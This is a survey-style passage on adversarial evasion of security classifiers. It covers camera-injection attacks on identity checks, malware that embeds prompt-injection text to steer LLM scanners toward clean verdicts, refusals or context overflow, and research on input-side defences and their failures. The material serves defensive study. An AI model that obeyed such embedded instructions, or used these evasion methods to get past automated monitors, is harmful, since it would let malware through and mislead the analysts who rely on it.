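According to the Serbian edition, the laboratory performs no presentation attacks, so a bank needs evidence from tests of both presentation and injection attacks. Suppose a product stops 99% of masks and screens but only 40% of injected videos. An attacker who can do either will choose injection and succeed 60% of the time, even if the product is improved to stop 99.9% of masks and screens. The US Department of Homeland Security runs independent tests of identity products, but FinCEN's description of them mentions only detecting false documents, matching selfies and testing for liveness, not checking the video's origin.

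France's cybersecurity agency has gone further. Since 2021, its certification scheme has required tests with both kinds of attack and with fraudulent documents. Rules elsewhere are still developing. CEN approved its specification provisionally for three years, and ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a first working draft of an international equivalent in April 2025. Carta, who edits both texts, runs a laboratory that sells such tests and so has an interest in making them compulsory.

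### Proving that a video came from the camera

Carta separates defences against the inserted material from defences against the method of inserting it. The first group includes random instructions for the user, human reviewers and software that looks for traces of manipulation. The second includes protecting the camera from tampering, examining technical data about the session and making the app harder to modify. FinCEN lists third-party webcam plug-ins as a warning sign, because they can play an old video as if it were live. Plug-ins can also have innocent uses, so finding one justifies further checks but doesn't prove fraud.

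A stronger approach is for the device to prove where the video came from. In one possible design, the server sends a new random number *n* at the start of each session. A protected component in the phone, connected to the camera, holds a secret key *k*. It calculates a fingerprint *H*(*v*) of the recorded video and returns the signature

σ = Signₖ(*H*(*v*), *n*).

The server accepts the video only if the signature is valid for that video and that number. A stolen recording fails because the attacker can't sign it with the new number, and an altered video fails because its fingerprint no longer matches. In 2021, one of the security experts Lan interviewed called for a similar security module, which phone makers would build in to stop attackers from bypassing the camera.

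If an attacker can replace the images before the protected component signs them, the signature will certify a false video. The European specification does not evaluate the cryptography in such components, so a bank would need separate evidence that it is sound. Many customers also use laptops whose cameras can't sign video. The bank would lose legitimate business by refusing them, but if it accepts unsigned video, attackers can avoid the protection by submitting unsigned video too.

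A valid signature also doesn't prove that a real person was in front of the lens. An attacker can point a genuine camera at a screen and get a signed video of a fake. Signing still helps the bank because it forces the attacker back to a presentation attack, which liveness detectors are better at recognising.

According to iProov, the Hong Kong group altered the image on the identity document, so signing the selfie would not have stopped them. The document image needs its own proof of origin, which a modern passport provides through a chip containing the holder's photograph, protected by the issuing country's digital signature. A bank that reads the chip can compare the selfie with a photograph the applicant could not have edited, instead of trusting a picture of the printed page.

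## Language models that read malware: text written for the scanner

When a language model analyses malware, the text it reads carries no reliable sign of whether the analyst or the malware's author wrote it. Since at least January 2025, some malware authors have tried to exploit this by adding text to their files that the model might treat as instructions. Placing such text in material a language model reads is called prompt injection.

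Attackers who put text for the scanner in their malware seem to have different aims. Some want the model to label the file clean, some want it to refuse the task, and others try to fill its context window before it reaches the malicious code.

### From a file to a written verdict

In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026), of Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes a pipeline in which software extracts the readable text from a suspicious file and sends it to a language model. The model may return a verdict, help prioritise files, or explain to an analyst what code does. A rule that blocks files can act on the verdict directly, and an analyst may rely on the explanation without reading the code.

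A model can read a script directly, but it needs other tools to read a compiled program. Cisco Talos has shown how to connect models to disassemblers and decompilers, which turn a program back into text that a person or a model can read. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) explains that taking malware apart by hand is repetitive, while a model can sometimes explain an entire program in seconds. Some of these systems also let the model run commands on a computer, so a successful injection could do more than produce a wrong verdict.

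### The question and the file in one sequence

A language model reads its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Let *s* be the operator's standing instructions, *q* the analyst's question and *t* the text from the file. The model produces an answer *a* with probability

*P*(*a* | *s*, *q*, *t*).

Markers can show where *t* begins, and training can teach the model to give *s* and *q* priority, but *t* still enters the same calculation and can influence any part of the answer. *GuardBreaker* (2026), a report from the Slovak antivirus company ESET, describes this as a design weakness in today's models, which have no "dependable boundaries" between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

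The game text that misled Cylance's antivirus product only raised a score, regardless of what the text meant, and could not change the network's task. Text in a language model's input can change the task, for example through an instruction to work on something else. A language model can also fail in more ways, since it might refuse, give a garbled reply or accurately describe only half the file. Its output is usually partly random, so the same file may pass on one run and fail on the next.

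The attacker's work is easier here than in most of the earlier cases. A comment in a script has no effect when the script runs, so adding one cannot break the malware. The attacker also doesn't need to know the model's parameters or calculate anything.

Models can mistake where text came from even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In its tests, another antivirus company, G DATA (2026), gave a model the output of a tool for examining Office files. The tool prints its own web address at the top of its output, and the model mistook the address for something found in the malware. GPT-5.1 later made the same mistake.

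An attacker's text can cause an error by giving the model an instruction or a false description of the file, which the model may accept as evidence. Fetterman recommends building pipelines so that text from a sample is "always treated as evidence, never as instruction". That would stop an instruction from working, but the model would still have to check a false description against the code.

### Text that asks for a clean verdict

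The earliest example in Fetterman's collection, FRUITSHELL, uses both methods. It is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A two-line comment at the top tells AI systems that they don't need to analyse the file and falsely describes it as a harmless mathematical exercise.

Over the 15 months after someone first uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of the nine was a version of FRUITSHELL. They ranged from simple scripts to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL. The copying shows that several people thought the comment was worth adding, but it doesn't show that the comment worked, because an author can easily paste in two lines and may never learn why a scanner missed the file.

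Fetterman counts 84 samples in four families (FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE) from January 2025 to July 2026, an average of fewer than five a month. The count doesn't measure how many computers the malware reached, since an attacker may have sent one sample to thousands of people and another to nobody.

In June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program called Skynet to VirusTotal. It contained text telling a language model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply with a set phrase meaning that it had found no malware. When Check Point Research tested the program on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 soon afterwards, both models ignored the text and continued the analysis. The program seemed unfinished, since it displayed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere. The test covered one clumsy piece of text and two models from April 2025,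 so it is weak evidence about better-written text or other models.

Attackers have also put such text in package repositories, the public collections from which programmers download ready-made code. A malicious package can spread quickly because other software may install it automatically. ESET cites a case that the security company StepSecurity found in PyPI, the main repository for Python. The attackers had instructed any model reading the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. Another company, Socket, examined the same wider campaign and found fake system instructions that imitated the operator's own text. The attackers had also included material on forbidden subjects, apparently to make the model refuse.

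### What "35% of test runs" could mean

Talos also tested how well such text works. According to Fetterman, the best techniques "steered the outcome in the attacker's favor" in about 35% of runs, so the average for all techniques was presumably lower.

The summary at the top of Fetterman's post gives this figure without the models, the prompts or a definition of a favourable outcome, all of which affect what the number means. If Talos counted refusals as favourable, for example, some of the 35% would be harmless in a pipeline that blocks any file the model refuses to analyse.

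Interpreting the 35% also requires knowing how often the models miss malicious files without the added text. In a separate test by the internet company Cloudflare, described below, models missed about a third of malicious scripts that contained no such text. If Talos counted every missed file, ordinary errors could account for much of the 35%. The word "steered" suggests that Talos compared each result with the model's normal answer, in which case the added text would account for the full 35%.

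The percentage of runs in which an attack works can also hide differences between files. The text might work in 35% of runs for every file, or in every run for 35% of the files. Repeating the analysis would help only in the first case. A defender could then analyse each file three times and block it if any run found malware, which would reduce the attacker's success rate to 0.35³, or about 4%, if the runs were independent.

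### One hundred scripts and seven models

*Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a test by Cloudflare, which lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its network and uses language models to look for abuse. In March 2026, Cloudflare's researchers were investigating a surge of scripts that used Workers to run VPN and proxy services when they noticed a script with thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI systems in several languages.

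The researchers first added similar notices to excerpts of about 1,500 words. This backfired with most of the cheaper models, because so many claims of safety made the code look more suspicious. They then took 100 whole scripts known to be malicious or abusive, scattered between one and 1,000 comments through each, and sent them to seven models in 18,400 requests. They did not name the models, but divided them into two groups, fast and cheap models and flagship models.

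One cheap model detected 90% of the scripts without the comments and 67% with no more than 20 comments. Another flagged 91% of the scripts when they contained 1,000 comments, treating the repetition as a sign of malice. Small numbers of comments had little effect on a flagship model, but its detection rate rose from 67% to 76% at 1,000 comments. Text that helps an attacker evade one model can therefore make detection by another more likely, and an outsider seldom knows which model a scanner uses.

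Cloudflare concludes that comments work best when they make up less than 1% of the file. Its figures for file size suggest another explanation.

| Scripts | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Average without added comments | 67% |
| Comments under 1% of the file | 53% |
| Comments over 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 KB | Near 100% |
| Files over 3 MB | 12–18% |

Twenty comments make up a much smaller share of a large file than of a small one. The group with less than 1% comments therefore probably contains many large files, which the models often missed anyway, while the group with over 25% is probably mostly small files, which they nearly always detected. File size, rather than the comments, may explain at least part of the difference between 53% and 99%. When Cloudflare compared files of similar size, adding 20 comments raised detection in one group by 4.9 percentage points. The first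 cheap model's drop from 90% to 67% is better evidence that the comments can reduce detection, because the same collection of scripts was tested with and without them.

The language of the comments also changed the results. One cheap model's detection rate rose by 14 percentage points when the comments were in Russian, and two flagship models treated scripts as more suspicious when the comments were in Chinese or Arabic than when they were in English. This helped detection because every script in the test was malicious or abusive, but it also means the test can't show how often the same models would flag a harmless script with Russian comments.

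### Making the model refuse

ESET's main case comes from an attack on a target in Ukraine by UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia. The group used a script to download MATCHBOIL, a program that installs further malware and only this group is known to use. A comment in the script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

The comment has nothing to do with the script, and the attackers presumably didn't want an answer. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, and a refusal could end the analysis before the model reached the malicious code. This could work if the model treated the comment as a request from the user, even if it would not have classified the script as harmless or followed an instruction from its author.

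The refusal may also come from outside the model. Cloudflare notes that many companies that host models process requests before they reach the model and process its answers afterwards. A filter that blocks any request mentioning certain subjects could stop the analysis even if the model would have recognised the comment as part of a file. A security company that rents a model may be unable to change such a filter. In the Talos newsletter *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, Bianco (2026) argues for letting defenders customise these safeguards.

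ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected the target to use AI in its defences. The group had recently checked for other analysis tools on computers it attacked, which supports this reading. But a comment takes so little effort to add that the group could have included it in case some scanner used a language model, without knowing anything about this target.

A model can also return an unusable answer instead of refusing. When a script contained 1,000 or more comments, two of Cloudflare's flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or ignored the required format. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers from its comparison of comment ratios, so the detection rates in that comparison cover only files that received a valid answer.

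As an invented example, suppose a model gives no usable answer for 20% of malicious files and detects 76% of the rest. A pipeline that fails open lets the unanswered files through and stops 0.80 × 0.76 = 60.8% of the malware. One that fails closed also holds back the unanswered 20%, so it stops 80.8%. A refusal helps malware get through only in the first pipeline, but ESET warns that attackers could also cause delays by forcing more files into human review.

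### Filling the space before the malicious code

Every language model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. ESET describes a package on npm, the main JavaScript repository, that repeats a short, friendly phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. The attacker apparently wanted to fill the window so that the model never received the rest of the file.

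Whether this works depends on what the pipeline does with a file that is too long. If it sends the model only the beginning, the model may correctly find no malicious code in it, but the result is wrong if a downstream component treats that answer as a verdict on the whole file. Organisations that run smaller models on their own computers may be more exposed, since Cisco Talos lists limited context size among the difficulties with local models.

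Large amounts of ordinary code can have a similar effect to the phrase in the npm package, but would look less strange to anyone who opened the file. Programmers routinely combine their own code with large libraries written by others, and some of the scripts in Cloudflare's collection included such libraries. The detection rate for those scripts fell to between 12% and 18%. Cloudflare considers this its most important result and concludes that hiding malicious code among harmless code works better than lying to the model about it.

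Some of that loss may come from the way Cloudflare ran the test. The models' input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, and the researchers shortened 47 of the 100 scripts to fit. Files over 3 MB exceeded every model's limit, so the researchers must have shortened all of them and may have cut out some of the malicious code. But Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code well within their limits when thousands of harmless lines surrounded it. The low detection rate therefore seems to have two causes, and the published figures don't separate them.

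### Whether a scanner can always find the text

Fetterman argues that text of this kind "must always be plaintext and therefore is always detectable". A model must be able to read the text to respond to it, so a simple search can find it too. Talos built a set of research tools around this idea. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that the tools use up to 24 filters to search the information that malware databases hold about a file, including text extracted from it. One filter looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. Researchers can run the search without downloading or running the malware.

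The argument is sound for the text that enters the model, but that text may differ from what is in the stored file. Malware authors often encrypt the text in their programs, and Skynet's author encrypted most of it. If a model has tools that decrypt this text during the analysis, it could read an instruction that a search of the original file would miss. The defender would have to search any new text before it reached the model.

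A search can also find the text without recognising its purpose. Exact copies of FRUITSHELL's comment are easy to catch, but a new author can choose different words. A broader rule would catch more of them but would also flag harmless software, since some programs that work with AI contain instructions for a model. Cloudflare warns against treating such programs' documentation as a reason to classify them as malicious. Conversely, a filter that looks for text about malware analysis might miss GuardBreaker's request about nuclear weapons, although that request would be suspicious in almost any script.

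Attackers can also mislead a language model without such text. In April 2026, engineers at the security company Elastic (2026) spent a week trying to make compiled programs harder for Claude Opus 4.6 to understand. They had AI write software to scramble the code, then tested the results on the model and improved them. They report that several techniques were effective. The project covered only analysis that doesn't run the program, so watching a program run might still have exposed it. This result doesn't conflict with Fetterman's claim, which is about text, but a scanner that finds every suspicious sentence would still be vulnerable to scrambled code and very large files.

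The added text can also get a file caught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker sends a malicious file to 1,000 organisations. In 100 of them, a language model classifies the file and would normally catch it, but the added text gets the file past 35 of those. The other 900 use conventional scanners that would normally miss the file, but 5% of them have a rule that detects the text. The attacker gains 35 organisations and loses 45, and would have done better to leave the text out. Adding it could become worthwhile if more organisations relied on language models or fewer searched for the text.

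### Evidence of success against real products

The attempts are well documented, but there is little evidence that they work against products. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), an article on a small security news site, points out that public reports name no model or product that GuardBreaker got past. Check Point Research named the two models it tested, but the attack failed on both. Cloudflare measured substantial effects, but on models it did not name and with comments that its own researchers had inserted.

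The lack of reported failures is only weak evidence that products are safe. A company whose scanner fails has little reason to announce it, and a file that is judged clean may never be examined again. This affects Talos's search less than most, because its filters can find suspicious text regardless of a scanner's verdict, as long as the wording is close enough to the patterns they match.

Many products also use checks that don't rely on a language model. According to Socket's analysis of the package attacks, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), pattern matching, text extraction and rules about behaviour still work on these files. Socket considers the trick practical against "naive LLM-first triage systems", in which the language model processes the file first and its output determines what happens next.

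*Bypassing AI Malware Analysis with Prompt Injection* (Melo, 2025), published on the site of the security vendor Pangea, reports a successful attack under roughly those conditions. Melo wrote a calculator program that secretly gave an attacker remote control when the user added two numbers, then used prompt injection to get it past AI agents that lacked conventional tools such as signatures and behaviour monitoring.

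Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products and can benefit from concern about a new threat. Check Point published two accounts of the Skynet sample. In one, its researchers wrote that the attempt "was probably not close to working". The other, a company post titled *AI Evasion*, also reported the failure but presented the sample as the first sign of "a new category of threats". Some of these companies have also published unflattering findings. Talos described its own results as inconsistent, and Cloudflare published a serious weakness in a kind of system it uses itself.

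Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that only 12 samples in its 2026 collection of AI-related malware, or 3%, had appeared on computers protected by the company's software. Such measurements are rare, but this one can't show how common text written for scanners is, because the collection covers many uses of AI in malware, including programs that merely borrow the name of an AI product. It does show that a sample in a malware database may never have been used in a real attack. UAC-0099 did use the GuardBreaker script against a target in Ukraine.

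## Defences that act on the input: what they achieve and where they fail

Because most of these attacks work by changing a classifier's input, an obvious response is to filter, transform or check inputs, or to train the model to withstand altered ones. Researchers have proposed many such input-side defences over the past decade, usually with impressive results in their own tests, but most failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

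### Attacks designed for the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Testing only with older attacks gives little evidence of security, because a real attacker can change tactics in response to a new defence. If the designers revise the defence, they need to test it with a new adaptive attack.

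The paper also recommends trying several attacks on each input and counting the defence as having failed on that input if any of them succeeds. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 30 of 100 inputs, with no overlap. Reporting only one attack gives a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60%.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting altered images against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six methods did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. Against an attacker who had the detector's parameters, five of the ten made the model no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple images.

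One of the ten methods added a category for altered images to the classifier and trained it on examples of them. On handwritten digits, it detected 98.5% of altered images from an attacker who didn't know about the method. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained model directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger than for the original model. Another method used a separate network as the detector. Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one function, searched for images that would fool both, and again succeeded every time.

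Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from leading machine-learning conferences, and found that most of them added no robustness.

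The designers had often reused an adaptive attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had given the attack an objective that did not correspond to fooling the model, so even a perfect search might have failed. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks and well-known techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive testing could not be automated, but they wrote this before AI coding agents existed.

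The same problem has reappeared with language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises many academic studies for still testing defences only with attacks that are not adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past all twelve recent language-model defences it tested, most of them more than 90% of the time.

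### Cleaning the input

A defender can try to remove an attacker's changes before the classifier sees them, for instance by compressing an image or filtering out noise. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) lists denoising, compression and randomness among the simple approaches known to be ineffective.

These approaches fail because an attacker can include the cleaning step in the calculation. Many cleaning steps are not differentiable, which seems to prevent the attacker from working out a gradient. But a good cleaner changes an ordinary input very little. The attacker can therefore run the real cleaner to get the score, then calculate the gradient as if the cleaner had left the input alone. If the cleaner behaves randomly, the attacker averages the gradient over *n* runs:

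average gradient = (1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*ᵢ(*x*),

where *f*ᵢ is the model's score with the random choices made in run *i*. Tramèr and colleagues describe both techniques as standard tools.

Cleaning the input works better when the defender knows that some of the material has no legitimate use, as with the dummy content that misled PDFrate. A secret key can also help, as it did in tests of Gmail's defence, where it was used to scramble file bytes.

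### Detecting altered inputs

A detector only has to reject an altered input, not classify it correctly. Tramèr proved that, in one important sense, this is not much easier, because anyone with a detector that is robust to changes of size ε can build a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2.

Suppose the detector labels the original input *x* correctly. For every altered version within a distance ε of *x*, it either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Now an attacker changes *x* into *x̂*, at a distance of at most ε/2. The new classifier first runs the detector on *x̂*:

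- If the detector accepts *x̂*, the classifier uses the detector's label, which must be correct.
- If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches for any input *x′* within ε/2 of *x̂* that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label.

The search must find something, because *x* itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Whatever it finds also has the correct label, because

*d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x′*) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

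The argument resembles a result about error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2 yields a detector robust to changes of size ε.

The search makes the new classifier impractical. Magika reads 1,536 bytes, and there are about 8 × 10²⁵ ways to change exactly five of them. A faster search could examine only promising candidates, but it might miss the required one.

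The result is still a useful check on claims about detectors. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust simply by using more computation on each input. A claim that a detector is far more robust than the best classifiers is therefore suspect. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. One detector was reported to have 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% accuracy at that size. Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks.

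Results for detectors with a mathematical guarantee closely match the theory. On a standard set of small colour photographs, the best such detector Tramèr cites had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The best comparable classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% when the limit was 4 levels.

The proof requires a measure of distance in which going from *x* to *x̂* counts the same as going back, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The size of a contiguous patch fails the second condition, as Tramèr points out. A measure based on the changes a malware author can make may fail the first, because adding an import to a program is often easy while removing one may break it. The proof also covers only detectors that judge each input by itself. It doesn't apply to a system that also compares a customer's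 recent submissions or checks which camera sent a video.

### Adversarial training

In 2021, Tramèr described adversarial training as the only empirical defence (one supported by tests rather than proof) that had "stood the test of time". The best result at the time on the same colour photographs, without extra training data, depended heavily on how much the attacker could change them.

| Largest change to each pixel, out of 255 levels | Accuracy under attack |
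|---|---|
| 2 | 85% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 44% |

Such models can correctly classify every altered image in their training set, but they have difficulty doing the same for new images. More data may help more than longer training.

The attack used in training also matters. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences that combined adversarial training with other methods were less robust than adversarial training alone, because their designers had trained them against a weak attack. PDFrate's developers made a related mistake by preparing their model for changes that attackers could hardly make.

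The best results in malware detection look stronger. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) ran eight attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs that each model had detected, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. Without protection, a random forest resisted all eight attacks on 81% of the programs, and another model built from decision trees did so on 75%. Adversarial training raised this to about 95% without reducing ordinary detection. But the 1,033 altered programs used for training seem to have come from the same software as the test attacks. The result is therefore good evidence that the models resist familiar attacks, but much weaker evidence that they would resist a new method or an attack lasting more than a minute.

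Other studies found a larger drop in performance. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which adversarial training reduced a malware model's detection rate to between 84% and 90%. Magika also lost accuracy when its developers trained it against larger changes.

### Certificates from a vote between windows

A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer on a particular input, so defenders don't have to guess which attack comes next. A common way to get a certificate is smoothing, which classifies many partial or randomly altered versions of an input and takes a vote.

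Saha and colleagues applied this idea to MalConv, a neural network that reads up to 2 MB of a program's raw bytes. They adapted a method that *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) used for images. Their version, DRSM, divides the input into equal windows, classifies each one separately and takes the majority vote. An attacker who changes bytes in one window can affect only that window's vote.

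Suppose that 20 windows vote 16 to 4 that a file is malicious. In the worst case, every window the attacker touches switches from "malicious" to "harmless". After *k* switches, "malicious" still has a majority if

16 − *k* > 4 + *k*,

which means that *k* must be less than 6. The verdict therefore survives any change that touches at most five windows, since the vote would still be 11 to 9. Six switches would produce a tie. DRSM counts ties as malicious, so under its own rule this file would survive six.

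Each of the 20 windows holds about 100,000 bytes. If an attacker overwrites a continuous run of *p* bytes and each window has *w* bytes, the run touches at most

⌈*p*/*w*⌉ + 1

windows, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra 1 is there because the run may start partway through a window. To stay within five windows, *p* can be up to 400,000. The attacker could replace any 400,000 consecutive bytes, a fifth of everything the model reads, without changing the verdict.

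When the changes are scattered, however, six altered bytes in six different windows could be enough to remove the majority, at least in the worst case that the proof must cover.

Splitting a file into more windows gives more votes, but each window contains less evidence. The table shows DRSM's results on a test set of recent programs. Certified accuracy is the share of all files, harmless and malicious, that the model classified correctly by a large enough margin that a change touching two windows could not alter the result.

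| Windows | Accuracy on unaltered files | Certified accuracy | Size of the overwritten run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary MalConv) | 98.6% | None | None |
| 4 | 98.2% | 12% | 200,000 bytes |
| 8 | 97.8% | 41% | 250,000 bytes |
| 12 | 95.9% | 46% | 170,000 bytes |
| 16 | 93.3% | 49% | 120,000 bytes |
| 20 | 91.2% | 53% | 100,000 bytes |
| 24 | 90.2% | 54% | 80,000 bytes |

With 20 windows, only 28% of files had a certificate for a run of 400,000 bytes, so the example file would be among the better protected.

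DRSM also resisted some attacks that its certificate does not cover. One attack, which moves pieces of code around within a program, evaded ordinary MalConv 89.5% of the time, DRSM with four windows 42% of the time and DRSM with 20 windows 1% of the time. But the versions with four and eight windows, which kept their accuracy near 98%, remained vulnerable to an attack that enlarges the file's header. It succeeded on 72% of files against the four-window version and 78% against the eight-window version.

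### Inserted bytes and random deletion

The window argument assumes that the rest of the file stays where it is. If an attacker inserts one byte near the beginning, every later byte moves along by one place, and the last byte of each window moves into the next. All 20 windows may then have different contents, so the certificate no longer applies. The votes might hardly change in practice, but the proof can't rule out a larger change. Bytes added at the end cause less trouble because nothing else moves. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) treats overwritten and inserted bytes as separate attacks for certification.

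*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) develops a certificate that covers inserted, deleted and replaced bytes together. The system deletes most of a file at random, classifies what is left, and repeats this many times. The final verdict depends on the share of these classifications that each category receives.

Suppose the system deletes each byte with probability *p*, and an attacker makes *r* edits. The chance that random deletion removes every trace of the edits is at least *p*ʳ. When it does, the remaining bytes are the same as they could have been without the attack. It doesn't matter that an inserted byte pushed the others along, because the system closes up the gaps after deleting and does not keep track of positions. If a share μ of the votes was originally for "malicious", the attack can reduce it by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. With a threshold of half the votes, the verdict is safe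 as long as

μ − (1 − *p*ʳ) ≥ 1/2.

If *p* is 99.5% and 99% of votes are for "malicious", the certificate covers 134 edits. Even a unanimous vote would raise that only to 138. To cover more edits, the system has to delete more of the file, which leaves less evidence for the classifier.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with MalConv on two collections of Windows programs. Here the certified size is the number of single-byte edits the median file could withstand.

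| Collection | Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | None |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | None |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 |

The best-known result is a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 edits. Deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on the Sleipnir2 collection and by 12 points on the VTFeed collection.

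The researchers strengthened the certificates for malicious files by requiring fewer votes to call a file malicious. This raised the median certificate for these files on Sleipnir2 to as many as 582 edits without reducing accuracy. By the same formula, that corresponds to a threshold of roughly 5% of the votes. Lowering the threshold weakens the certificates for harmless files, but attackers have little reason to make a harmless file look malicious.

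A limit of 128 bytes is useful against some attacks. Huang and colleagues ran a large set of handwritten signatures on a sample of programs and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could often defeat a signature by changing that few. But Skylight's attack on CylancePROTECT added about 60 KB of relevant text, several hundred times the limit. In tests with six published attacks, most of which made changes far beyond the certified limit, the smoothed model was still the more robust of the two against four.

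The certificate's guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the system estimates the share of votes from a sample. Certifying each file takes on the order of a thousand model runs. At Gmail's half a million attachments a second, certifying every file would take around 500 million model runs a second.

### Newer certificates

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improved on random deletion by making the deletion rate depend on the length of the input, since a long text can lose a larger share of its words and still be recognisable. A system that aims to keep about 100 words, for example, deletes 90% of a 1,000-word message and 99% of a 10,000-word one. Across four text collections, including one for spam detection, the method increased the average certified size by more than 50% and lost at most two percentage points of accuracy compared with earlier certified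 methods. The study did not test malware, but the idea may work there too because file sizes vary a great deal.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) smooths the features computed from a Windows program instead of the program's bytes. The system makes 50 versions of the feature list, sets a random fifth of the feature groups to zero in each, adds noise to a tenth of the remaining features and takes a vote. Accuracy on unaltered files was 99.8%, as good as without the defence.

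But the claimed guarantee is doubtful. Its formula comes from a method that adds noise to every feature, while this system adds noise to only about 8% of them in each version. Any given feature reaches the model unchanged in about 72% of the versions. If the model has a sharp cut-off for that feature, a tiny change could switch all those votes at once, which the formula doesn't account for. A defender also can't tell from a limit in feature space how many bytes an attacker may change.

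The tests are inconclusive. Giri and colleagues altered malware with a tool that automatically rewrites programs, but the undefended model still caught 99.8% of the altered programs. The defence made a clear difference only when the researchers also added random noise to the features. At the highest noise level, the undefended model caught 84% of the malware and the smoothed model caught 99.6%. Random noise is much easier to withstand than changes an attacker chooses to mislead the model.

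Gimenez and colleagues question whether a limit on the size of a change suits malware, and propose a guarantee that doesn't depend on one. Their detector uses only features that an attacker can increase but not reduce, such as the number of sections in a program. Its score can only rise as those features rise, so an attacker cannot lower the score by changing them.

The models used 40 features chosen because they are hard to manipulate. Models with a full guarantee of robustness withstood every attack but were poor at ordinary detection. A neural network with the guarantee scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one only 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A random forest with the same features and no guarantee did so 94.6% of the time and still resisted the attacks on 98.5% of files. The choice of features therefore provided most of the practical benefit, while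 the guarantee added little protection and made detection much worse.

This guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot reduce a feature's value. Someone with the malware's source code might remove an import instead of adding one. Features that record proportions are also unsuitable, because adding other material lowers the proportion without removing anything. When the researchers trained a neural network of this type on a standard set of thousands of features, many of them easy to reduce, it was less robust than an ordinary network.

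### Monitoring sequences of queries

A query attack usually consists of a long sequence of similar inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for such sequences instead of judging each input alone. The system stores a compact description of every query and compares each new query with the stored ones. If two are too similar, it can reject the new query or ban the account.

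According to *Blacklight* (2020), the first version reset itself after each detection and caught only a small share of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. Blacklight stores short fingerprints of each query, which are faster to compare. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defences of this kind reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as little as 0%.

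That result did not hold against adaptive attacks. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes an attack that uses its first queries to learn how the defence measures similarity, then keeps later queries far enough apart to avoid detection. On several image datasets, its success rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100% within a reasonable number of queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports evading Blacklight again with a modified version of an older attack.

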